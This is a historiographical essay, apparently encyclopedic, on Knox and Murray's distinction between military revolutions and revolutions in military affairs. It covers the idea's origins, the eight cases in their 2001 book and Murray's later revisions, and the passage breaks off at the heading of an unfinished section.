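# Knox and Murray's distinction between military revolutions and revolutions in military affairs

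## Where the distinction came from and what it says, 1955–2001

The historians MacGregor Knox and Williamson Murray use "military revolution" to mean a change in war that remakes society and the state along with the armed forces, and that no army or navy directs. A revolution in military affairs (RMA) is a smaller change, confined to the military, that armed forces try to bring about on purpose. It combines changes in tactics, organization, technology and doctrine (an armed force's agreed teaching on how it will fight).

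The French Revolution is an example of a military revolution, the larger kind of change. In 1793 its leaders, facing invasion, placed citizens and their property at the disposal of the state, and the French army tripled in size in less than a year. No general had planned this, and France's enemies won only once they were willing to mobilize their own populations. The German defeat of France in 1940 is an example of a revolution in military affairs, the smaller kind. The German army had spent most of two decades working out how the different arms should fight together, and its opponents had no comparable doctrine.

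Knox and Murray gave the distinction its standard form in *The Dynamics of Military Revolution, 1300–2050* (2001). Knox taught at the London School of Economics. Murray, an emeritus professor at Ohio State University, was by then at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the US Department of Defense. He had already published most of the argument in "Thinking About Revolutions in Military Affairs" (1997), an article in *Joint Force Quarterly*, the journal of the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff.

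### Roberts and the seventeenth century

In the book's opening chapter, *Thinking about revolutions in warfare*, Murray and Knox (2001) trace the idea to historians of early modern Europe and to Soviet military theorists, two groups with little in common.

The historians' side of the distinction began in 1955, when Michael Roberts, a British specialist on Sweden, gave his inaugural lecture at Queen's University Belfast. He argued that Sweden under King Gustavus Adolphus had begun a "military revolution" that swept away older ways of organizing and fighting across the West. Black, in *Was there a Military Revolution in Early Modern Europe?*, dates it to 1560–1660 and describes it as Dutch and Swedish innovations in tactics, drill and doctrine. According to Parker's summary in *The Military Revolution, 1560-1660* (1976), the main change for infantry on the battlefield was that lines replaced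 enormous squares of pikemen.

Roberts argued that the new formations, and the drill they required, helped create the modern state. A line held only if its soldiers had practised loading, firing and keeping their places on command. This practice took months, so a ruler who had paid for it had reason to keep the men on through the winter. Permanent armies needed regular pay, which required taxes and officials to collect them.

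Historians argued about this for decades. Parker questioned Roberts's version and later extended the revolution to cover 1500 to 1800. Clifford Rogers, in *The Military Revolutions of the Hundred Years' War*, identified two earlier upheavals, an "Infantry Revolution" and an "Artillery Revolution" in which gunpowder ended the long advantage of defenders in sieges. Murray credits Rogers with the step that mattered most for the later distinction. At a sparsely attended conference session in March 1991, Rogers suggested that there had been a series of military revolutions from the Middle Ages to the present. Murray and Knox report that by then most specialists accepted that European warfare had changed fundamentally in Roberts's period, but that military historians of other periods had largely ignored the debate.

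### The Soviet theory and the Office of Net Assessment

In the 1970s and 1980s Soviet officers wrote of a military-technical revolution, the transformation of conventional war by sensors, computers and precise long-range weapons. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, said in 1984 that such weapons could raise the destructive potential of conventional arms "by at least an order of magnitude" and bring them close to weapons of mass destruction in effect. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank, quotes the remark. The Soviets called the central device the "reconnaissance-strike complex". Sensors covering a wide area would find, say, a column of tanks far behind the front, computers would pass the location to a missile unit, and the unit would fire a missile that released guided submunitions over the column.

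Much of the hardware was American. Gray, a strategist, begins his account of the idea's ancestry with the laser-guided bombs of the Vietnam War, then turns to "Assault Breaker", a 1970s US project to hit Soviet armour deep in the rear with rocket-delivered smart bomblets. Andrew Marshall ran the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's small unit for long-range comparisons of military power. He later recalled, in a foreword that CSBA published, that in the mid-to-late 1970s the United States was laying the groundwork while Soviet theorists thought about where it would lead. The office first used the idea competitively, reasoning that since the developments plainly worried the Soviets, further American investment in them would worry the Soviets more.

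After the Cold War, Marshall's office asked whether the Soviet theorists had been right and gave the question to Andrew Krepinevich, then an army lieutenant colonel. He finished an assessment in 1992 and published a historical version of the argument for a wider public in 1994, as *Cavalry to Computer* in The National Interest. For Krepinevich, a military revolution happens when new technologies, spread through many military systems, combine with new operational concepts and new organizations to change the character of conflict. Technology usually underlies such a revolution but does not produce one alone. Krepinevich counted about ten since the fourteenth century and found that their pace varied. The change from wooden sailing ships to steel, turbine-driven dreadnoughts took roughly half a century, while developing nuclear weapons, with their missiles, doctrine and organizations, took about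 fifteen years.

Krepinevich also treated revolutions in warfare as separate from wars. The Second World War convinced the world's armies and navies of the value of armoured breakthroughs and aircraft carriers, but military services had already developed both in peacetime. This was a warning for Washington, because an early lead had not guaranteed lasting dominance in the past.

Krepinevich's terms can confuse anyone who reads the two literatures together, because most of the ten cases he called "military revolutions" are what Knox and Murray call RMAs. Roberts had earlier used "military revolution" for something that helped to build the modern state.

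### The Gulf War, the Pentagon and Quantico

The 1991 war against Iraq made a specialists' hypothesis fashionable. A US-led coalition used stealth aircraft, guided bombs and satellites to beat a large army with much Soviet equipment in a ground campaign of a hundred hours. *Signs of a Revolution*, a 1995 editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine, compared the 150 individual targets that coalition aircraft hit on the first day with the roughly fifty target sets that the US Eighth Air Force struck in all of 1943. It also included a forecast of 1,500 targets hit in the first hour. The comparison with 1943 is loose because a target set can contain many targets and the Eighth Air Force was still building up that year.

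Gray dates the public arrival of the RMA concept to 1993 at the latest and credits Marshall's office with it. "Revolution in military affairs" replaced "military-technical revolution" because defence planners thought the older term put too much weight on technology. The new phrase soon appeared in budget arguments. In the summer of 1997 General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued in Joint Force Quarterly for personnel cuts and base closures to pay for new equipment, saying the forces had to modernize "to realize the revolution in military affairs".

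Murray's article in the same issue was sour in tone. He called RMA a buzzword and suspected that much of the enthusiasm for it rested on "only the slightest knowledge of the historical record". The issue also carried a letter from James Blaker, a defence analyst who was sure that an American revolution was under way. Replying to an earlier piece by Murray, Blaker wrote that historians "have trouble dealing with rapid changes" and lose their authority in revolutionary times.

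RMA proponents and historians disagreed about whether a military revolution could be planned. Brookings' *Beware the RMAnia* observed that most proponents thought people create these revolutions deliberately, through a mix of technology, institutional change and new ways of fighting. If so, a defence department can decide to have one. Historians schooled in Roberts's work were thinking of changes to whole societies, and they doubted that anyone could have ordered them.

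In April 1996 Knox and Murray met with a small group at Quantico, the US Marine Corps base in Virginia. The group included Rogers, Parker, Dennis Showalter, Holger Herwig, John Lynn, Jonathan Bailey and Allan Millett. Murray wrote in his article that his argument for two separate phenomena owed much to that meeting, and to Rogers and Herwig in particular. The 2001 book, *The Dynamics of Military Revolution, 1300–2050*, also grew out of papers from Quantico. In a review for a US Navy journal, Sullivan (2003) blamed the conference for the narrowness of the book's eight cases, which come almost wholly from British, French, German and American history.

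### How the two categories differ

Military revolutions and revolutions in military affairs (RMAs) differ first in scope. Military revolutions, in Murray's words, "recast the nature of society and the state as well as of military organizations". They therefore change how much military power a state can produce, while an RMA changes what a force can do with the power it has. In *Why RMAs Still Matter*, published in The Strategy Bridge, US Air Force officer Rich Ganske draws lessons from the book and argues that RMAs have little influence above the level of battles and campaigns. He also repeats Knox and Murray's warning that an RMA is no "substitute for strategy".

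Murray was less consistent about what military revolutions change. He writes in his article that they altered "the nature of warfare in the West", but a few pages later he insists that friction, fog and chance belong to the fundamental nature of war and will never go away. The usual solution is to say that war's nature stays constant while its character changes. The book avoids the problem by referring to changes in the framework of war, meaning the political, social and economic conditions under which states raise and use force.

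The causes differ too, and the historians and the Pentagon disagreed most about them. Vast social and political changes drive military revolutions. RMAs have many ingredients, and Murray thought the crucial one was usually conceptual. He listed some twenty possible RMAs since the fourteenth century, with the forces behind each, and only one, nuclear weapons, was entirely technological. Sullivan takes a stronger point from the book, that an RMA can happen with no major new technology, as in France in the late eighteenth century. Social and military causes can overlap, even in Murray's clearest example of a military innovation, the German campaign of 1940. Many German officers credited their victory to the fanaticism that Nazi ideology had given their troops, and Murray thought they had a case, since lead companies had kept crossing the river Meuse despite losses that reached more than 70 percent.

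Military revolutions and RMAs differ more sharply in how far people can control them. Murray compares military revolutions to earthquakes. They bring such wide political, social and cultural change that people can neither predict nor control them, and soldiers can at most "hold on and adapt". In this comparison, RMAs are the smaller shocks before and after. The right institution can gain a great deal from them, though the publisher's description of Knox and Murray's book says that armed forces have directed RMAs "usually with great difficulty and ambiguous results".

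Murray's evidence that institutions matter comes mostly from the years between the world wars. The German army set up 57 committees to study what had happened in 1914–18 and based its doctrine on their findings. The British army waited until 1932 to appoint one committee, and the next chief of staff suppressed its report. Britain's air force decided that technology had made the past irrelevant, then went to war convinced that its bombers would survive and find their targets.

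The earthquake comparison is about sequence as well as size. Some RMAs come before a military revolution, like tremors before the main shock, and others follow as armies work out what the new conditions allow. This fits the First World War well, since Admiral Fisher remade the British navy just before it, and tank, carrier and amphibious warfare came after. The comparison works poorly for the Middle Ages. Murray counts the English longbow as a tremor before the rise of the modern state, but about three centuries separate the two, and with a gap that long, almost any innovation could count as a forerunner of some later change.

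A military revolution can take less time than an RMA. Murray counts the First World War as a military revolution that took four years, and he thought it the most revolutionary of all in purely military terms. He wrote that a British or German battalion commander of 1918 would have understood the basic ideas of the battlefields of 1940 and even 1991, whereas one from 1914 would have had no idea what was going on in 1918. RMAs usually take a long time, and the peacetime ones took decades even in the twentieth century. Murray conceded that it was debatable whether to call them "revolutionary". The advantage they bring tends not to last. Ganske quotes the historian Mark Grimsley, who argued that frightened enemies copy quickly, so "battlefield imbalances are usually brief".

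Military revolutions "overlay each other", in Murray's phrase, and a later one does not cancel an earlier one. He concluded from this that no amount of new technology would make Iraq's army fight coherently, because Iraqi society had never gone through the creation of a modern state. His counter-example was the Vietnamese communists, who combined the fervour of the French Revolution with a xenophobic culture and defeated two great Western powers. The two cases support the claim that weapons alone are not enough. They give less support to the idea that a society must go through every revolution in turn, since North Vietnam had hardly industrialized and got its heavy weapons from the Soviet Union and China.

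### The list of 2001

The 1997 article named four military revolutions, and the 2001 book added a fifth, the nuclear revolution. John Morris, a US Army officer and historian, reproduces the later list in the Modern War Institute's *On the Precipice of a New Era of Warfare*. In the table, the RMAs beside the first four revolutions are the ones Murray linked to them in 1997, and those beside the fifth come from the 2001 book.

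| Military revolution | RMAs that came before | RMAs during and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The modern state and modern military institutions (seventeenth century) | Longbow; Edward III's strategy; gunpowder; new fortress design | New tactics in the Netherlands and Sweden; reform of French tactics and army organization; changes in naval warfare; Britain's financial revolution |
| 2 and 3. The French Revolution and the Industrial Revolution | French army reforms after the Seven Years' War | National mobilization; Napoleonic warfare; financial power based on industry; railways, rifles and steamboats |
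| 4. The First World War, which combined the first three | Fisher's naval reforms, 1905–14 | Combined arms; Blitzkrieg; strategic bombing; carrier, submarine and amphibious warfare; intelligence and information warfare; stealth (moved in 2001) |
| 5. Nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles | None | Precision reconnaissance and strike; stealth; computerized and networked command; far more lethal conventional munitions |

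In the last row, the 2001 book classes computers and precision weapons as RMAs that were aftershocks of the nuclear revolution. The link is plausible enough, since much of the early work on guidance, satellites and computerized warning was funded because of the nuclear rivalry. The developments that Ogarkov and Krepinevich had thought revolutionary therefore appear on the list as the smaller kind of change. Anyone who regards military AI as the next step in computing and precision strike would, on the 2001 list, have to call it an RMA too.

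In his 1997 article, however, Murray left open the possibility that the "information revolution" would be a military revolution. He wrote that people who expected it to transform society might be correct, and that if they were, neither society nor the armed forces would be able to predict its direction, which is how he described a military revolution. By 2021 he had returned to the question in *Thoughts on RMAs and the Rise of the West*, using a new term, "military-social revolutions".

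Nuclear weapons fit the distinction awkwardly. In 1997 Murray listed them among the possible RMAs, writing that their impact had been almost entirely political and that they had not changed warfare outside great-power competition. In 2001 Knox and Murray counted them among the military revolutions instead. The change is defensible, because a weapon that makes all-out war between great powers close to suicidal does alter the conditions under which states use force. But military revolutions are defined as beyond states' control, and governments built these weapons deliberately, through funded, directed programmes. The better reading is probably that states controlled the invention of the weapons but not its consequences.

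### Tests for a new case

Three questions for telling a military revolution from an RMA follow directly from Knox and Murray's definitions, though they did not publish a checklist. Does the change recast society and the state, or only the armed forces? Does it alter how much military power a state can generate, as taxation did in the seventeenth century and mass mobilization did in the 1790s? Could a general staff or a defence ministry have directed it? An RMA also requires armed forces to combine several kinds of change into a new way of fighting, so an army that buys new equipment but keeps its old concepts has not had one.

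Other tests are inferences from how the authors handle their examples. The most useful is to ask what a beaten rival must change to catch up. Napoleon's enemies had to call on whole nations. The British and French armies of 1940 needed better doctrine and training, and Murray thought that if the French units on the Meuse had followed the doctrine they already had, they might well have stopped the German infantry's crossing. One can also ask whether a state that missed the change could catch up later by buying what it lacked, which is the question behind Murray's remark about Iraq. His example of the battalion commander is a less reliable test, because it measures only how far fighting has changed, and a large enough RMA might pass it.

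All of these tests are easier to apply to the past. Murray wrote that the formula of an RMA is rarely apparent at the time, and that historians began to work out what had happened on the battlefields of 1914–18 only in the 1980s. A military revolution is even harder to identify at the time, because the main test is its effects on society and the state, which Murray said nobody can foresee.

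## The eight historical cases in the 2001 book

Knox and Murray's book has eight case studies by eight historians between its introduction and conclusion. The cases run from the 1320s to 1940, and the chapter titles roughly indicate which category each belongs to. The chapters on Edward III's England, Prussia from 1840 to 1871, and Germany in 1940 have "RMA" in their titles, while those on the French Revolution and the American Civil War have "military revolution". The chapters on Louis XIV's army, the battle fleets before 1914, and the First World War have neither term in their titles.

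### England and France before 1789

Clifford Rogers covers the earliest case in *As if a new sun had arisen*. When Edward III came to the throne in 1327, England was a third-rate military power. By 1360 the poet Petrarch was writing that the English, once "inferior to the wretched Scots", had overturned the military glory of France. *Beyond the Medieval military revolution* (2017), which tests such claims against the career of one of Edward's earls, lists the usual ingredients as new technology, effective infantry, new methods of recruitment and new leaders. The advantage lasted unusually long. Murray explained in 2021 that the French tried to copy the longbow but failed because archers had to train from childhood to draw a 150-pound bow. The French recovered only in the fifteenth century, with cannon that could break castle walls in days. Rivals could not copy this RMA because their society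 did not produce the archers, an obstacle supposed to be typical of a military revolution.

John Lynn's chapter, *Forging the Western army in seventeenth-century France*, covers part of the first military revolution on the 2001 list, the creation of the modern state and its army. Rowlands (2010), in the *General introduction* to a study of that army, writes that by 1693 Louis XIV had more than 400,000 soldiers on paper and about 320,000 in reality. Lynn thinks "evolution" fits the evidence better than "revolution", and that the change owed little to technology. Asian powers had gunpowder too, and he argues that Europe's critical advantage over them was drill. His evidence supports Knox and Murray on technology. Their definition of a military revolution depends on what a change does to society and the state, so a slow change can still count as one.

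### The French Revolution

Knox's own chapter, *Mass politics and nationalism as military revolution*, covers France in the 1790s, the model case of a military revolution. He argues that the immense power of modern industry has hidden the origins of military revolutions. They normally result, he says, from ideological, political, social, economic and demographic changes that go much deeper than any technology. France fits this argument well because its soldiers used much the same muskets and cannon as the soldiers they beat.

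At first the Revolution weakened the French army. *Levée en Masse*, a history of the idea of mass mobilization, describes four years of mutiny and revolt in which many aristocratic officers left the country, followed by a disastrous defeat at Neerwinden in March 1793. Men were also going home as their enlistments ran out. Lazare Carnot, a former royal engineer, sat on the Committee of Public Safety, the Revolution's wartime executive. He pushed for the levée en masse, or mass levy, which became law on 23 August 1793. The law, which HistoryNet reprints, placed all Frenchmen "in permanent requisition for the service of the armies" until the enemy had left the Republic's territory. Young men were to fight. Married men were to make weapons and carry supplies, women were to sew tents and work in hospitals, and old men were to give rousing speeches in public squares.

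European kings had fought mainly with paid professionals, foreigners and unlucky conscripts, and had asked most of their subjects only for taxes. The revolutionaries claimed that the state belonged to its citizens, which let them demand service from all of them. Linch (2012) puts the French army at about 750,000 men in 1794. That is more than twice the actual strength of Louis XIV's largest army, though the French population had grown by only about a third. Because generals could replace their losses, they could seek battle more often.

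Linch adds that the decree assumed citizens would serve willingly, that in practice the government needed much coercion, and that formal conscription came later. This undermines the legend of a nation rushing to arms but does little to weaken Knox's argument, because Louis XIV had also used force to fill his regiments and his officials never raised nearly as many men.

France's enemies could copy its skirmishers and army corps fairly easily. Copying the size and commitment of its armies was harder, because a king who armed the whole population had to be able to trust it. Prussia faced this problem after Napoleon crushed its army at Jena and Auerstedt in 1806. Showalter (2014), in *Failed, broken, or galvanized?*, describes how Prussia rebuilt what was arguably a "broken state". The military reformers Scharnhorst and Gneisenau wanted an "alliance between government and people" and came to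 see military service as the essence of citizenship. The government abolished serfdom, opened officers' commissions to commoners and, in 1813, created a citizen militia, the Landwehr.

Russia fits less well. Its army did as much as any to defeat Napoleon, but its soldiers were serfs who served for twenty-five years, and the tsar left the social order alone. A large enough country could apparently match revolutionary France without becoming like it. The French Revolution had permanently increased what a state could demand in war, but for half a century after 1815 most governments chose not to demand it, and most of the great powers went back to long-service armies. Rulers wanted soldiers who would shoot at rebels when ordered, but Showalter thinks there was also a sound military reason. Napoleon's huge later armies, at Borodino and Leipzig, had fought less well than the smaller ones that won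 at Marengo and Austerlitz.

### The American Civil War

The American Civil War combined the mass politics of the 1790s with railways, telegraphs and rifles. In *Surviving military revolution*, Mark Grimsley gives much the same causes for military revolutions as Knox does, and adds that such revolutions affect even the purposes for which a state fights. He contrasts these revolutions with the "predictable, domesticated technological asymmetries" that Pentagon commentators called RMAs. The war fits his view, because both sides had the new weapons and neither gained a lasting advantage from them. Krepinevich noted in The National Interest that it took years for either side to understand what rifled muskets had done to Napoleonic tactics. Both sides also underestimated their opponents' fervour, according to a Washington Free Beacon review of a later history of the war.

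### Prussia, 1840–1871

Dennis Showalter's chapter, *The Prusso-German RMA, 1840–1871*, is about how the Prussian army tried to adapt to short wars for limited ends. Prussia needed to be able to fight such wars after 1815, but it had inherited the mass army of 1813. Half the infantry regiments in each corps belonged to the Landwehr, and money was so short that many recruits got only a few weeks of drill. By the 1840s, Showalter writes, the army was a "ponderous blunt instrument". Many of its reservists were family men in their thirties who resented being called up.

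The army first tried a new rifle, the breech-loading "needle-gun" designed by the gunsmith Johann Nikolaus von Dreyse, which fired when a long needle pierced the paper cartridge. A soldier could reload it faster than a musket, even lying down. The army ordered 60,000 in December 1840 and kept them secret in its arsenals. Officers worried that excited soldiers would use up all their ammunition, and many soldiers did in the fighting of 1848–49. The rifle could not make up for poor training, and a French observer thought one of the army's exercises in the 1850s was bad enough to compromise the whole profession of arms.

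Prussia's early military use of railways was also a failure. In 1850 it called up almost half a million men in a dispute with Austria but had no serious plan for moving them. Units lost their equipment, and men, animals and supplies piled up at the stations. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the general staff in 1857, treated this as a planning problem. Until then the staff had spent its time on maps, war games and history. Under Moltke it set up a railway section, sent out mobilization orders by telegraph, and put each battalion, squadron or battery on a single train so that it arrived intact. The time the army needed to assemble against France fell from more than a month in 1867 to twenty days by 1870.

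Albrecht von Roon, the war minister, reorganized the troops themselves. He raised the annual call-up from 40,000 men to just over 60,000, kept them in the active army for three years and in the reserve for four, and moved the Landwehr to garrison duty. His reforms and Moltke's depended on each other. Riflemen fighting in loose formations needed long training, and trained reservists were useful only if they reached the frontier in time. Moltke also wanted to send several armies forward by separate routes and unite them on the battlefield. This required units of roughly equal quality, because nobody could predict which would face the hardest fighting.

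In the war of 1866 against Austria, Prussia used five railway lines to move most of its army to Bohemia in less than a month. At Podol, one Prussian company fired 5,700 rounds in thirty-three minutes. The Austrians lost 1,000 of their 3,000 men in that fight, and the Prussians lost 130. A week later, at Königgrätz, one Prussian division of twelve battalions did most of the damage to an Austrian force of forty-nine battalions. By 1870 the needle-gun was out of date. France had a better rifle, faster trains and more double track, but it lacked what Showalter calls "a concept for the effective use of these advantages". Prussian infantry suffered heavy losses in the first frontal attacks, until their officers switched to looser formations with concentrated artillery support.

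The Prussian case closely matches the definition of an RMA. Officers chose the components, tested them and combined them over some thirty years, but they controlled less of the process than the result suggests. Dreyse survived his early failures because he had friends at court. Parliament refused to pay for Roon's reorganization, which went ahead anyway during a constitutional crisis that brought Bismarck to power. By the mid-1870s every major continental army had the railways and the rifles, and most had something like the general staff. Rivals later formed alliances against Germany.

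The political effects of Prussia's victories are harder to reconcile with a category that Knox and Murray confine to the military sphere. Showalter writes that the changes allowed Prussia "to alter the very structure of the European state system". An RMA can evidently have enormous political results when the state that carries it out wins the war. Prussia differed from France in the 1790s because its reformers left their own social order largely in place, and most of their rivals could catch up by reforming their armies.

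### Battle fleets and the First World War

Holger Herwig wrote the only naval chapter, *The battlefleet revolution, 1885–1914*. He opens with two ships from the career of the British admiral John Fisher. HMS Warrior, on which Fisher served as a gunnery lieutenant in 1863, displaced 9,180 tons, made 14 knots and cost £265,000. HMS Queen Elizabeth, which entered service in 1914–15 while he was First Sea Lord, displaced 27,500 tons, made 24 knots and cost £2.6 million. Britain and Germany both mastered the new technology, but Germany got little for its money, and its fleet spent most of the First World War in port. According to a summary by the Centre for Maritime Historical Studies at the University of Exeter, a 1991 article by Herwig found that Admiral Tirpitz's reasons for building the German fleet were all illusory and that the effort led to bankruptcy.

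In *The First World War and the birth of modern warfare*, his chapter in the book, the British artillery officer Jonathan Bailey argues that modern war began in 1917–18 with indirect fire, in which gunners use maps, aerial observation and calculation to hit targets they cannot see. This let commanders plan to strike an enemy's guns, headquarters and reserves at the same time as the front line. Bailey regards the tanks and aircraft of 1939–45, and even the information age, as "complementary and incremental improvements" on that model. If so, the precision strikes of 1991 refined an idea more than seventy years old. Zabecki (2015), in *Military Developments of World War I*, likewise holds that almost everything about battlefield operations in 1918 remains valid today. Bailey's chapter covers both of the book's categories, since the fusion of industry and ideology was a military revolution and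 indirect fire was a change within armies. 1914-1918-Online's *Warfare 1914-1918* similarly describes a tactical RMA underneath the larger revolution.

### May 1940

Murray's chapter, *May 1940*, is about an RMA that developed between the wars. He writes that the people who developed the new techniques remained uncertain of their potential until "the grim audit of war". The German campaign in France appeared to settle the matter for armoured warfare.

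Equipment explains little of the German victory. Conetta (2006) points out in *We Can See Clearly Now* that France spent a larger share of its national product on defence between the wars than any other power. French artillery was larger and better than Germany's. France had more tanks than Germany used in the west, and many of its aircraft were competitive, although too few had reached operational units.

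The two armies had different expectations. French commanders remembered the slaughter of 1914–18 and planned to fight the opening battles from prepared positions, gain time and counter-attack later. They designed their armoured divisions to support infantry and controlled their artillery centrally to mass its fire. These arrangements were suited to fighting an enemy who advanced at the pace of 1918. The Germans combined tanks with infantry, engineers and guns in the same divisions, used aircraft as "flying artillery", and let officers near the front decide what to do next. Radio made this practical. Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940* notes that German tanks carried radios on the orders of Heinz Guderian, one of the army's leading tank generals, while the French were short of them. French orders took so long to reach the troops that the situation had often changed.

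Murray's subtitle calls the German RMA contingent and fragile. It was contingent because the result depended on events that could easily have gone differently. The original German plan put the main attack through Belgium and the Netherlands, roughly where the Allies expected it. The Belgians got a copy by accident, Hitler pressed for something bolder, and the main attack moved south to the wooded Ardennes hills. Meanwhile, the French sent most of their best troops north into Belgium and the Netherlands and kept too few in reserve. In *Success of the German Army*, an interview with Laurence Rees, the historian Geoffrey Wawro calls the victory "almost accidental". The historian Ernest May also rejected the idea that Germany had crushing superiority, according to a review of his book in America.

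The German method was fragile because it needed surprise and speed. Armoured columns could not easily break a deep and determined defence, a quick opponent could cut them off from behind, and they could not keep up their pace for more than several weeks. The Allies tried to exploit this on 14 May, when the Royal Air Force attacked the German bridgehead on the Meuse and lost 44 aircraft in 72 sorties, according to Byford's *The Battle of France, May 1940*. In the Soviet Union a year later, distance, weather and the size of the country exposed weaknesses that the French campaign had been too short to reveal.

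The victory was not a fluke, though. The Quarterly Review article objects that armies make their own luck, and the tank radios are a good example. In *Germany's new form of war*, another of Rees's interviews, Adam Tooze stresses German leadership and the failure of British and French commanders to react in time. The most reasonable conclusion is that German training let officers exploit the opening the Allies gave them.

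Showalter writes in his chapter that RMAs are most likely to come in peacetime from armed forces that think they are falling behind. This fits the German army of the 1920s, which the Versailles treaty had limited to 100,000 men. Conetta instead thinks Germany's lead came more from a willingness to run risks than from superior insight. He also thinks the early adopters of RMAs since 1789 have tended to be revolutionary or dictatorial regimes with ambitions abroad.

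### The book's lessons and its verdict on the American RMA

In their *Conclusion*, Murray and Knox apply the cases to the common 1990s claim that the United States was leading an RMA. Satkiewicz (2021), who reviewed the book for Comparative Civilizations Review, lists four general lessons from the chapter: technology is not the primary factor; armed forces arrive at an RMA gradually, by preparing for realistic scenarios; their doctrine has to be coherent; and they have to work within a particular strategic situation and accept that war is uncertain and chaotic.

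The evidence is strongest on technology. France had the better rifle in 1870 and the better artillery in 1940, and lost both times. Preparing for realistic scenarios means having a definite enemy and a definite problem to solve, as Moltke had with Austria and France. Krepinevich had likewise written in 1994 that expectations about likely enemies do most to determine whether a military fully exploits a revolution. But a definite enemy is not enough, since Tirpitz had one in Britain and still built a fleet that could not defeat it. The German army had a superb method of fighting in 1941, and its government used it to attack the Soviet Union while still at war with Britain. An RMA cannot replace strategy, because a government must still decide which wars to fight.

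Murray and Knox thought that the American forces of the 1990s were failing on these counts. In Sullivan's summary, the services had adopted new technologies without integrating with one another. More seriously, they had not tried to relate their weapons, doctrine, organization and training to the country's strategic problems. Murray and Knox admitted that this was extremely hard without an identifiable enemy. On the last page, which Satkiewicz quotes, they warn against "fielding superior weapons platforms rather than effective military forces", and add that one of America's enemies might launch the next RMA.

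The book appeared about a month before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and both reviewers read the warning with them in mind. The attacks were hardly an RMA in the book's sense, since an armed force could not fight a campaign by hijacking airliners. The war in Afghanistan is better evidence for the book's argument. The Taliban lost Kabul within weeks, but American forces then fought a guerrilla war for most of twenty years before withdrawing.

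### What eight Western cases can and cannot establish

Sullivan thought every essay outstanding but wanted two or three times as many. He regretted the absence of the Dutch, Danes, Swedes, Spanish, Italians, Poles and Russians, all of whom had helped to transform Western warfare. Sweden is a strange omission, because Roberts built the original theory on it. Sullivan most harshly criticised the lack of a chapter on the Red Army, since the editors stress the Soviet contribution to the idea of an RMA. Soviet officers developed a doctrine of deep armoured attack in the 1930s. Stalin had its best-known advocate, Marshal Tukhachevsky, shot in 1937, and the army had to relearn much of the doctrine during the Second World War. That history would have been a good test of how far armed forces can direct an RMA when their own government purges them.

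Sullivan also noted that Herwig's essay draws attention to the gaps in the book's naval history. The book has no chapter on fleets under sail or on naval warfare after 1918, when aircraft carriers and submarines transformed it.

The editors say that the essays deal with the changes in war that marked the rise of the West. Western cases alone cannot explain why other societies did not follow the same path. Japan, which Murray described later, would have been a useful comparison. During their sixteenth-century civil wars, the Japanese adopted gunpowder weapons as fast as the Europeans did and built fortresses with similar features. They stopped competing once the country was politically stable and its invasion of Korea had failed. Murray's account suggests that constant rivalry between states did more to sustain military change than anything peculiar to European culture.

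The book also mostly covers changes that worked. None of its eight chapters is about a force that pursued an RMA for years and got nothing from it, although the French air force, which concentrated on strategic bombing from 1936 and neglected the army's needs, would have been an example. A single case can disprove the idea that better technology is enough to win, but the eight cases cannot show how often planned RMAs succeed, or whether the conditions in the concluding chapter separate the successes from the failures. Conetta observes that French planners in the 1930s broadly followed the advice that experts now give. They studied the previous war, and they had a known enemy and a consistent doctrine.

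The book offers less support for the larger category, military revolutions. Its list of them includes nuclear weapons and the Industrial Revolution, but neither has its own chapter, and the Industrial Revolution appears mainly through its effects on later wars. Lynn doubts that "revolution" is the right word for the seventeenth century. The claim that nobody can direct a military revolution therefore rests mostly on the French Revolution, the American Civil War and the First World War.

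## Criticism of the distinction and Murray's own changes to it, 2001–2024

Murray kept revising the list of large revolutions for the rest of his life. In 2021 he presented a new version at a war-history forum in Japan, where he called them "military-social revolutions" and referred readers to a 2017 book for the longer argument. The last version is in *The Dark Path*, which Yale University Press published in 2024, the year after he died. In a review for the US Army War College, Nagl (2026) considers the book a synthesis of Murray's career.

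StrategyPage's *Book Review* gives the 2024 list with its dates. Jones's *Book Review* for the Australian Army's research centre gives the same five in the same order.

| | 2001, with Knox | 2021 paper | 2024 book |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Modern state and its military institutions, seventeenth century | Nation state, fifteenth century to the end of the eighteenth | Modern state, sixteenth century |
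| Second | French Revolution | French Revolution | Industrial Revolution, from about 1750 |
| Third | Industrial Revolution | Industrial Revolution | French Revolution, 1789 |
| Fourth | First World War, combining the first three | American Civil War, then the two world wars, combining the French and Industrial Revolutions | American Civil War, 1861, combining the same two |
| Fifth | Nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles | Science, information technology and communications, from the last years of the Second World War | Science and computing, 1944 to the present |

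### The first and fourth revolutions

In his 2021 account, Murray starts the first revolution earlier because he had come to see gunpowder artillery as its cause. Once cannon could break castle walls in days, engineers in Italy built low, thick fortresses whose angled bastions covered one another with fire. The first went up in 1515 at the papal port of Civitavecchia. An attacker had to surround such a fortress and wait, which could take 40,000 men, plus more to hold off a relieving army. Armies of that size drove the growth of the state, which Roberts had traced to infantry drill. In Murray's new account, drill comes later, as one RMA among several.

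Jeremy Black, a British military historian, argues in *A Military Revolution* (1991) that the hundred years after 1660 better fit the label "military revolution" than the century Roberts proposed, and that strong armies resulted from domestic stability rather than producing it. Murray calls the relationship between state and army "symbiotic", which concedes part of Black's argument about cause.

Murray also calls gunpowder weapons "the first revolution in military affairs", although the 2001 book had applied the term RMA to Edward III's earlier reforms. He argues that gunners could keep improving cannon, while the longbow led to no further development. This test is odd for a historian who usually thought ideas mattered more than equipment. Edward's reforms also involved much more than the bow, so the paper gives little reason to drop them from the list of RMAs.

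Moving the start of the fourth revolution to 1861 makes the list consistent with Grimsley's chapter in the 2001 book, which had already treated the American Civil War as a military revolution. Murray credits the Union's victory partly to railways. By 1865, the US Military Railroad ran 433 locomotives over 2,600 miles of track and was the largest rail organization in the world, according to a passage from *The Dark Path* quoted by StrategyPage.

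With the new dates, the comparison of military revolutions to earthquakes no longer fits well. Murray had once cited the First World War as a military revolution that took only four years, but under the 2021 dates the fourth revolution runs from 1861 to 1945 and the first lasts more than three centuries. "Revolution" therefore has to refer to how deep a change goes, whatever its speed.

### What the new fifth revolution implies

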